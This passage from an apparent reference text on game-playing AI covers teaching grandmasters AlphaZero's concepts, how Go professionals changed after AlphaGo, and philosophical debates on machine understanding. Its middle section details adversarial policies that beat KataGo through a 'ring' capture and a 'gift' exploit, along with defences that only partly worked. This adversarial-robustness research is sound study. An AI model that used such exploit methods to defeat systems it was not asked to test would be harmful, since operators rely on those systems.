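Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach world-class chess players some of AlphaZero's knowledge. Their 2025 paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the journal version of the 2023 study *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

Other researchers had already probed AlphaZero's network for human concepts. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that human chess lacked, so they couldn't start from examples that people had labelled and used AlphaZero's tree search instead. For any position, the search produces one line of play that AlphaZero rates as best and many that it rates lower. If there is a reason for the choice, it may be detectable in the network's activity along the best line.

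The researchers therefore looked for a concept vector, v, that gives a higher score to each position in the best line than to the matching position in a worse line. The score is v·z, where z is the network's activity in one layer. Suppose that z consisted of only three numbers, and that the researchers had two pairs of lines:

| | Activity in the best line | Activity in a worse line |
|---|---|---|
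| Pair A | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 3) |
| Pair B | (4, 2, 2) | (3, 2, 1) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) gives a score equal to the first number. The scores are 2 against 1 in pair A and 4 against 3 in pair B, so the vector fits both pairs. The vector (0, 0, −1) fits pair A, where the scores are −1 against −3, but not pair B, where they are −2 against −1.

In the layers that Schut and colleagues searched, z has 16,384 numbers, so a great many vectors may fit. They looked for the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because this sets most entries to zero and removes irrelevant detail. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best answer without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours. To reduce the number of vectors that fit by accident, they also compared the best line with worse lines that branched off a few moves later.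 For plans to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison.

Many of the resulting vectors represented ideas that people already had, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used several methods to remove them.

The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that explains the disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

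They then checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because learning from a stronger network might improve its play whatever the concept. They kept a concept only if its examples improved the student much more than the random positions did. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

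To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They reconstructed each concept vector from the main patterns in each set of recordings, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

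A concept that passes the novelty test fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but some grandmaster may still have had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that almost any new chess concept will be related to known ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage, but they argue that it can still be new in the kinds of position where it applies.

### A bishop move with a hidden purpose

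For each remaining concept, the researchers looked for positions in which the concept's vector separated AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moves a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

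The seemingly pointless detour has weakened the shelter around Black's king by getting the pawn to advance. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count, and continues developing pieces. White has the better position with Black's pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

Strong players already knew that provoking a weakness can be useful, but they would rarely connect this idea with giving up a queen for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who saw these puzzles called the queen move useful but said the pawn advance that follows was "not natural".

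Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They add that this description may not fully capture the concept, and that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They can identify the vector and show examples, but they can't yet define the concept precisely.

### What four grandmasters learned

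Four grandmasters took part in the study. Schut and colleagues describe them all as current or former world champions. The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's lines of play.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, and never gave the players a name or description for any concept.

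| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the gain came from 8 increases, 3 ties and 2 decreases, which add up to 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be distinguishable from chance, but much less clearly. Nearly half of the gain came from one player, who had solved no puzzles in the first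 phase.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. After the second phase, the players knew that the answers tended to be quiet, counterintuitive moves, and may have looked harder for them. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely with champions, who routinely look for unusual ideas. They could have tested it by showing another group AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, much as they did with the student network. If that group had improved just as much, the improvement would not have come from the particular concepts.

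The study also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured how well grandmasters could predict AlphaZero. Even after the lesson, they missed more than half of the puzzles, and nobody has shown that they went on to win more games.

The results are promising, but AlphaZero itself remains at the weak level, because it supplied the moves while people devised the search for concepts, removed the ones that didn't seem useful or new, and chose the examples. The study counts against the view, put forward by REINS, that playing against such a program is the only way to access its knowledge, because the researchers found teachable material by examining AlphaZero's network.

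AlphaZero combined with this method is also hard to place on Michie's scale. It may have helped people play better moves, which is the purpose of the ultra-strong level, but nobody has written its concepts down as rules, which the strong level requires. The grandmasters had to work out the reasons from examples. Chess students often learn from themed puzzles in the same way, but a weaker player might learn nothing from seeing the bishop go to g5.

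### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides much more data, although nobody designed lessons for the players. They studied AlphaGo's published games and later trained with their own engines. Lee Sedol said of his defeat, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned from AI mostly in that part of the game.

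To measure the quality of a move, they asked KataGo for its own choice in the same position and compared the estimated chances of winning:

decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 47%, the decision quality is 95%. The researchers allowed for differences between players, so the trend doesn't just reflect stronger people entering the profession.

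The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. In the 1980s, the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly and then fallen. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings and later abandoned them because they couldn't tell how good the openings were. Players can now check openings with an engine, so they are less likely to abandon good ones.

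The researchers measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in earlier games in the data. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. These scores tend to fall over time because each new game adds to the known sequences. After superhuman AI arrived, the scores rose instead, which means players were departing from known sequences earlier in the game.

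Shin and colleagues then estimated how much the quality of each type of move had changed:

| | Change in decision quality after superhuman AI |
|---|---|
| The first new move in a game | +1.11 percentage points |
| All other moves | +0.60 percentage points |

These gains add up over a game. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves. If each is 0.6 percentage points better, the player's estimated chance of winning after 60 moves would be about 18 percentage points higher against an opponent who hadn't improved. This calculation is rough, and it uses KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning if both sides play the rest of the game as well as an engine.

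The figures support the title's claim about novelty less clearly. Before superhuman AI, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards the gap shrank to 0.09 points, but the new move was still worse. Only one move per game counts as new by this definition, so it accounts directly for about 3% of the total improvement over a set of 60 moves. Novelty could have a larger indirect effect, since an early departure changes every position that follows, but Shin and colleagues say future research would have to establish whether it caused the improvement.

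### Did the players just memorise?

Professionals could have improved their openings by memorising the engines' moves without learning why they work. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Exclude the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice | The quality of the remaining moves still rose |
| Look at later moves, when the whole-board position is almost always new | Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50 |
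| Look at replies to an opponent who has just departed from KataGo's choices | Quality still rose |
| Look only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice | Players still left known sequences earlier |
| Add 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the known sequences | The trend in novelty hardly changed |

These results make it unlikely that players were only replaying whole-board sequences from engine games. The test with later moves seems especially strong, because 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21, and a player can't have memorised the best move for a board that nobody has seen.

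But much of what Go players memorise concerns only one corner. If both players follow a familiar joseki in each corner, the combination may be new even though they know every part by heart. Some joseki are also very long. The one in Shin Jin-seo's second game against KataGo lasted until move 53. So a good deal of any improvement in moves 21 to 50 could still come from memorisation.

Excluding moves that match KataGo's choice doesn't fully rule out memorisation either. Engines don't always choose the same move, and a position may have several moves that are almost equally good. A player who memorised Leela Zero's choice could therefore differ from KataGo and still score better than before. Players can also prepare for common mistakes, so a good reply to an opponent's departure from a known sequence may come from memory too.

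Shin and colleagues reasonably conclude only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation. We can't tell from their data how much of the improvement came from remembered sequences and how much from better judgement. To separate the two, researchers could give professionals unfamiliar positions in which a known joseki no longer works because of a stone elsewhere on the board, then compare those who trained with engines to those who did not.

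### After the opening

Players eventually run out of memorised moves, so their middle-game play is a better guide to what they have absorbed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* examines up to the first 200 moves of professional games played from 1980 to 2026. It measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, which the researchers call strategic tension.

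To calculate the tension of a position, the researchers repeatedly add a stone at a random empty point and use KataGo to estimate how this changes the control of each group of stones and each disputed area. They assign a strong link to groups and areas whose control consistently changes together or in opposite directions, especially if they are close to each other. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which grows when many links reinforce one another. It is w for two groups joined by a link of strength w, and 2w for three groups that are all linked to each other with that strength.

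Tension is high when several fights remain open, so one move may affect them all. A player can keep it low by settling one part of the board before starting another.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled well above its old level. It is now close to the tension in Leela Zero's games, which is slightly higher around the middle of the game.

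The researchers interpret this as people learning from AI to leave more of the board unresolved. They point out that general improvement can't explain the change, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners' games have the most tension, since beginners get into many close fights and leave weak groups everywhere. Professionals' games contain far fewer captures and range more widely over the board, as engines' games do.

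AI can't easily explain the start of the trend, though, because Go programs were still much weaker than professionals in 2008 and for several years afterwards. Professionals had probably begun to change their style for other reasons, and superhuman engines then accelerated the change.

Playing more like an engine also doesn't make a person as strong as one. When neither side was clearly ahead, human error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame as the fights accumulated, while the engines in the comparison seem to have kept theirs low throughout. The researchers suggest that limited working memory is part of the reason. A person can follow only so many unsettled fights at once, and may have to spend a move making a group safe to keep the position manageable. An engine doesn't have to simplify for that reason.

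Most of the measured gains from AI have come in the opening, where players can study a position at home, ask an engine for its choice, and practise the continuation. Even the best human player needs about two handicap stones against an engine, and Shin Jin-seo's second game suggests that this gap arises mainly after the opening. He made no mistake in the long joseki (a standard corner sequence), so almost all of the 14 points KataGo gained must have come later.

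## What do the programs' blunders show?

Even Shin Jin-seo took two handicap stones to beat KataGo. Yet a program that loses to amateurs has beaten KataGo without a handicap in more than nine out of ten games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), and its wins depend on one mistake that KataGo makes repeatedly.

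### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, to beat it, whereas in self-play both sides improve together. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. A beginner would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so the adversary first played early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

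The first adversary exploited the scoring. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, players have to capture dead stones before the game ends, or the territory around those stones does not count. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, because KataGo passed too early and the adversary ended the game by passing in reply. These wins are weak evidence about KataGo's understanding of Go, because human players would normally agree that the stones were dead and remove them.

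Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. The training used as much computing as one graphics processor does in 2,223 days, about 14% of what was used to train KataGo. The second adversary found a mistake in KataGo's play on the board itself.

### The ring

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, describes how the second adversary wins:

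1. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain that closes into a ring.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside, so the ring has enemy stones on both sides.
3. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures all of it, which decides the game.

For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

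David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. But some eyes are false. The stones around a false eye connect only through the eye itself, so the opponent can attack one part and force the owner to fill the eye. Players use the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

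The rule can fail when a group forms a ring, because the stones around the eye also connect around the ring. Two eyes that look false may then keep the group alive. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. Rings are very rare in KataGo's training games, so Wu thinks the network applies what it has learned from ordinary groups and gets the wrong answer. He says nobody is entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake.

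Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. In a later network trained on rings, activity had changed in the same places. The older network therefore responded to the closed ring, but its evaluation was still wrong.

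### More search helps, but not enough

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues gave it far more simulations than that.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
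| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but search clearly helps. It is a slow defence, since 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the network also guides the search. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search barely explores moves that would save it. The mistake becomes obvious only when the capture is a few moves away.

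The adversary, by contrast, gained nothing from more than 600 simulations per move. It wasn't winning by calculating further ahead than KataGo.

### Other programs, and a person without a computer

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong Go program. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs, as the adversary does, would normally win no games against such programs. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

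People used the idea more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the online server KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional given that many stones would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

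Pelrine's wins show that the weakness is general enough for a person to learn it from examples and use it against programs he hadn't studied. The adversary therefore hadn't just memorised a sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network.

### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained a new attacker against each defended program, because a program that stops the old attacker may have learned to counter only that attack.

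For the first defence, which began in December 2022, Wu had KataGo start a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from hand-written positions containing rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

The third defence used a different type of network. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so it might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

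| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move for the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
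| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker almost always lost once KataGo used 4,096 simulations, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at that level. But the final attacker still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 16 times as much search.

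The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. People find these differences subtle and every version about equally easy to defend against. But learning to handle one version gave KataGo little protection against the next.

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo plays a move that lets the opponent capture two stones. Normally KataGo could then capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the repetition were legal. More search corrects this mistake more easily than the one involving rings.

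The transformer's losses show that convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that meets only its own style of play may never explore such positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) complicates both explanations. The team trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. The convolutional network was still vulnerable, with an attack probability of 70% across 24 of the adversary's games. The other network, which mixed convolution with transformer layers, reduced this to 24% and recognised ladders more accurately.

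So the weakness isn't limited to self-play, though human games probably contain few rings too. The design of the network does seem to matter, but Ju and colleagues tested their networks on a fixed set of games. Tseng and colleagues found that resisting a fixed attack is fairly easy, so the mixed network might do much worse against an attacker trained to beat it.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has improved a lot since these tests. Its training site announced a large new network on 8 April 2026 and rates it the strongest so far. That summer, the developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a commercial analysis service that uses these networks, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement *Transformers are here*.

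Neither source gives results for rings. KataGo's ratings can't show whether the weakness remains, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which may all share it. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how the 2026 networks would do against a newly trained adversary.

In the undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. The number of liberties, the size of the eyes and the state of neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for anyone to add every case to the training data.

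### When every move can be checked

KataGo's error with the ring is dramatic, but a superhuman program may also make many small errors that no opponent punishes. In full-sized Go, nobody can count them because perfect play is unknown. Even on a 9-by-9 board, Wu found that KataGo kept changing its evaluations and refuting its own moves. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a forum post about KataGo's published analysis of that board, reports that most of the main lines have stayed stable since 2024, but that the evaluations of some side variations have changed a lot.

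In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used AlphaZero's method to train their own programs on two games that a computer can solve exactly. They then compared each of the programs' moves with a perfect solver's move.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four of their own. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

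The solver for Chomp gives each position s a number:

g(s) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that is not the number of any position reachable in one move

A position with g = 0 is lost for the player to move, so a winning move always leaves the opponent in such a position. On a 2-by-2 board, the winning first move is to take the bottom-right square. The opponent must then take the poison or one of the two remaining safe squares, in which case the first player takes the other safe square.

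| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in complete games | 21.5% | 39.1% | 52.6% |
| Errors in randomly generated positions | 41.1% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Games without an error | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Lost positions that the same player went on to win | 14.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The Connect Four figure may include errors that did not change the result, because the solver's score also rewards faster wins and slower losses. But in a sample game, the score moved repeatedly between winning, drawn and losing, so the program was also giving away real advantages.

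The programs played perfectly in the sample games on square Chomp boards, which have a simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poison, leaving a row and a column of equal length, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite arm. On a rectangular board, the arms have different lengths, so copying fails. The programs chose a losing first move in every game on these boards.

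Kong and colleagues explain the errors partly by how self-play generates training data. A player may give away a win but still win the game if the opponent misses the chance too, and training then labels the lost position as a success. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions. Leaving draws aside, the average result from those positions would be about −0.71, instead of the −1 that perfect play would give. The program can keep winning against opponents with the same weaknesses, so its mistakes don't always show up as losses in the training data.

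This explanation works less well for Chomp, because the programs made more errors there even though mislabelled lost positions were rarer. Kong and colleagues suggest that the learning signal may also be too weak when winning depends on one exact property of the whole board.

To test this, they added a loss term that rewarded the solver's moves. The error rate in complete games fell to 15.1% in Connect Four, 5.2% on the smaller Chomp board and zero on the larger one. But on the larger board, the program still missed the winning move in 6 of 35 random positions. It had learned to play perfectly from the usual start without learning a rule that worked in every position.

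The study used only two small games and three training runs for each version. A program that misses half of the winning moves in Chomp is also hard to call superhuman. The results therefore illustrate how self-play can hide errors, but we can't infer from them how many errors AlphaZero makes in chess or Go.

### A fortress in chess

In chess, a fortress is a position that the side with less material can hold indefinitely. Suppose White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a bishop that moves on dark squares. Black has only a king, which stands on a8, the corner where the pawn would promote. That corner is a light square, so the bishop can never attack it. White can't drive the king out, and closing in produces stalemate, which is a draw.

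White is 4 points ahead by the usual piece values. An engine that relied on material and a short search could rate this a clear advantage, because White keeps the extra pieces in every line it examines. A person who knows why the bishop is useless can recognise the draw at once and apply the same reasoning on the other side of the board with the colours reversed.

An engine can avoid this error by looking up the answer in tables of perfect play, like those Stockfish used in its 2018 match against AlphaZero. The tables give the result but not the reason for it, and they cover only endings with few pieces. When blocked pawns hold back a larger army, there are too many pieces for the tables, so the engine has to rely on its own evaluation and search. Its correct answer in the small ending is therefore no evidence that it would recognise a fortress with more pieces.

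### Does a blind spot show a lack of understanding?

The ring supports a simple argument that KataGo lacks understanding. A group of any shape dies when it loses its last liberty. A player who understood this would see that a ring can die like any other group. KataGo lets its rings die while predicting that it will win, so it must have learned patterns that usually give the right answer about capture.

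One reply is that people have blind spots too. Wu says that two-headed dragons fool human players at first, and professionals were wrong about the early 3-3 invasion for generations. Nobody concludes that these players didn't understand Go. But a person can usually grasp a two-headed dragon after an explanation and a few examples, while KataGo trained on many rings and still lost to new versions of them.

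Researchers found the mistake by training an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo for the equivalent of six years on a graphics processor. Nobody has tested a human professional this way. Such a search might well uncover strange and repeatable human errors, which is a good reason not to assume that people are free of similar gaps. Players had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting the ring, so the weakness rarely matters in ordinary games. Still, the difference in testing doesn't explain away KataGo's mistake, which an amateur can avoid.

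KataGo can misjudge rings of stones and still judge other positions better than people do. People had tried to work out perfect play on a 7-by-7 Go board since at least the 1990s. Wu reports that KataGo confirmed many of their conclusions but also found a surprising move they had missed, which seems to gain Black a point under Japanese rules. He stresses that this is strong analysis, not a proof.

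The failures are therefore evidence mainly against understanding as grasp, and specifically against the claim that KataGo represents the general conditions under which a group lives or dies. They are stronger evidence than another network's weaker play in Chess960, because rings occur under the normal rules on a normal board. Attempts to fix the problem add to this evidence, since after training on thousands of corrected examples, KataGo handled most familiar rings but still failed on variations that people find no harder.

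If understanding means performance, KataGo still understands more than human experts in ordinary games, where it makes better decisions than any person, as Shin's match showed again in 2026. But even with a nine-stone head start, the versions that Pelrine played did not reliably beat a human who knew about the ring.

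## Does playing better amount to understanding better?

The simplest reason to doubt that better play means better understanding is that chess engines can play some endgames perfectly by looking up their moves in tables, known as tablebases. Hardly anyone would say that a program doing this understands the positions.

### The endgame table

A computer builds the table backwards from the end of the game:

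1. It lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, including whose turn it is.
2. It marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move, and each stalemate as drawn.
3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position.
4. It marks a position as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Whatever is still unmarked is a draw.

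If the table also records how long each win takes, a program can look up the position after each legal move and pick the fastest win. Nothing in the procedure resembles a plan or a reason. In one position with a rook and a knight against two knights, the win takes 262 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought grandmasters could make no more sense of those moves than beginners.

Four chess pieces, such as two kings, a queen and a rook, can be arranged in about 30 million ways (64 × 63 × 62 × 61, doubled to count whose turn it is). Each extra piece multiplies the total by nearly 60. Sadmine and colleagues (2023) note that exact solutions exist for up to seven pieces, and use them to study the mistakes that even the best modern programs make. Looking up moves in a table of these solutions gives the strongest possible play in these endings. If playing better meant understanding better, the table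 would understand these endings better than AlphaZero or any grandmaster.

The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. The endgame table has the advantage that it exists and people have played against it.

One of them was Peter Leko, who later played for the world championship. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, he was 14 when he said that of course he could win with a queen against a rook, then failed to do it against the computer. At breakfast the next day he announced that he had found the strategy, which he had worked out in bed in the dark, and he proved it by playing flawlessly. Leko can't have memorised 30 million positions overnight, so he must have found a method that covers a great many of them.

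AlphaZero's network is more like Leko's method than like the table, because it has a fixed size and has to evaluate positions that never came up in training. The best figures come from a different chess network, which Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search. It had only one adjustable number for every 56 training examples, so it can't have stored them all separately, and it still played well in positions that were new to it.

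jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, a newsletter essay, treats this kind of compression as a sign of understanding. The essay imagines a small machine that correctly predicts the flashing lights of a much more complicated one. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, so the small machine must contain some simpler rule that captures what the complicated one does. The essay keeps "understands" in quotation marks and doesn't claim that the machine has mental states.

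Compression shows that a network has learned some general rule, but the rule may be wrong in places. KataGo's failure with rings of stones is an example, and it counts against KataGo's grasp of life and death in Go. But a complete table of Go positions could never make this mistake, because it would store each ring as a separate entry instead of extending a rule from ordinary groups.

### Searle's chess room

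Compression would have made no difference to the philosopher John Searle. Writing about Deep Blue in The New York Review of Books in 1999, he imagined a man locked in a room who can't play chess. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols back. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and if the rule book is good enough, the man wins. People outside conclude that he understands chess, but he doesn't even know that he is playing it. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand chess by following the program, no computer can understand it just by running the program.

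Searle thought that neural networks did not escape his Chinese room argument, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. This applies to AlphaZero, which runs on digital chips. The man in the room could do the network's arithmetic on paper, but the chess network needs about 1.5 billion multiplications per position, which would take him roughly 48 years at one per second.

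One reply is that we should look for understanding in the whole system rather than in the man. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked, "what do neurons know about chess?" Garry Kasparov understands chess although his neurons know nothing about it, so the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole system understands. Searle's usual answer was to let the man memorise the rule book, so that he becomes the whole system and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. But intuitions about a man who does billions of multiplications in his head are hard to trust. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related complaint in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999), where he saw Searle's argument as exposing a gap between traditional philosophical intuitions and what the sciences of mind were finding.

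Another reply applies to chess in particular. Searle said that Deep Blue's symbols could just as well stand for baseball plays or dance steps. That is a serious problem for a program that uses the word "hamburger" without any contact with hamburgers, but a chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves. If someone renamed all the pieces and kept the rules, the game would still be chess. A program that represents how the pieces move, what they threaten and how the game ends therefore captures nearly all of what chess terms mean. This also limits what anyone can conclude from chess about other fields, where words refer to things outside a set of rules.

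Searle was willing to assume that computers would do everything their admirers predicted, so neither match results nor the programs' blunders bear on his argument. His argument was about whether anything means something to the machine itself. He tied that to consciousness, which none of this reference's three senses of understanding requires. If he was right, AlphaZero has no conscious experience of chess, unlike Kasparov, but it could still make better decisions than Kasparov and represent what makes them good. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, a review article, raises the question of what grounds remain for denying that deep learning systems understand once they form hidden representations and new variables of their own. Searle would have answered that these representations and variables are just more symbols.

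### Dennett's degrees

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, agreed that a system can be very good at something without understanding it, and found such "competence without comprehension" throughout the living world, from bacteria upwards. He thought that comprehension is usually optional, and that it is partial and variable even in people. He recommended assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension unless its competence can't be explained otherwise.

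Dennett, unlike Searle, denied that there is a sharp boundary between understanding and not understanding. Big Think quotes him as saying, "There is no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found." A small child "sorta" understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett said he "sorta" understood E = mc².

Dennett's classification of minds suggests what the degrees might be. A Skinnerian creature tries things out and repeats whatever brings a reward. A Popperian creature tests its options in an internal model before it acts, so it can reject a bad idea without suffering the consequences. A Gregorian creature also uses thinking tools it has picked up from others, above all words. AlphaZero's training is somewhat Skinnerian, since results reward some moves and not others, and its tree search is close to what Dennett meant by Popperian, but it has nothing Gregorian.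 This fits his view as reported in *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of his 2017 book. He expected computers to become more and more competent but doubted that they would soon develop genuine comprehension, because they lack autonomy and the social practices that people learn from.

The programs' blunders resemble the mistakes a rat can make about food. A rat that falls ill after eating something with a particular smell can learn from that one experience to avoid the smell, as if it had a model of what is poisonous. But Dennett points out that the rat is easy to trick, because it relies on the smell and has only "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". KataGo's judgement of whether a group of stones will live seems similar. It is usually very good, but it fails when somebody builds a position where the usual signs are misleading.

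Dennett's "sorta" fits almost anything. If comprehension has no threshold, one person can say that AlphaZero understands chess a little and another that it understands chess deeply, and they have no way to settle the disagreement. His view therefore needs a way to measure comprehension. One possibility, suggested by Dennett's example of the rat, is to test how much a situation can change before the competence breaks down.

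*Higher Games* also makes a weaker argument. Dennett wrote that there was not yet any evidence that Kasparov's means of choosing moves were "so very unlike" Deep Blue's, since nobody knew how Kasparov's brain chose them. This is a fair answer to someone who is certain that the two are different, but it is not evidence that they are alike. Dennett also accepted that Deep Blue had to examine huge numbers of continuations that Kasparov could dismiss at a glance.

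### Reasons and explanations

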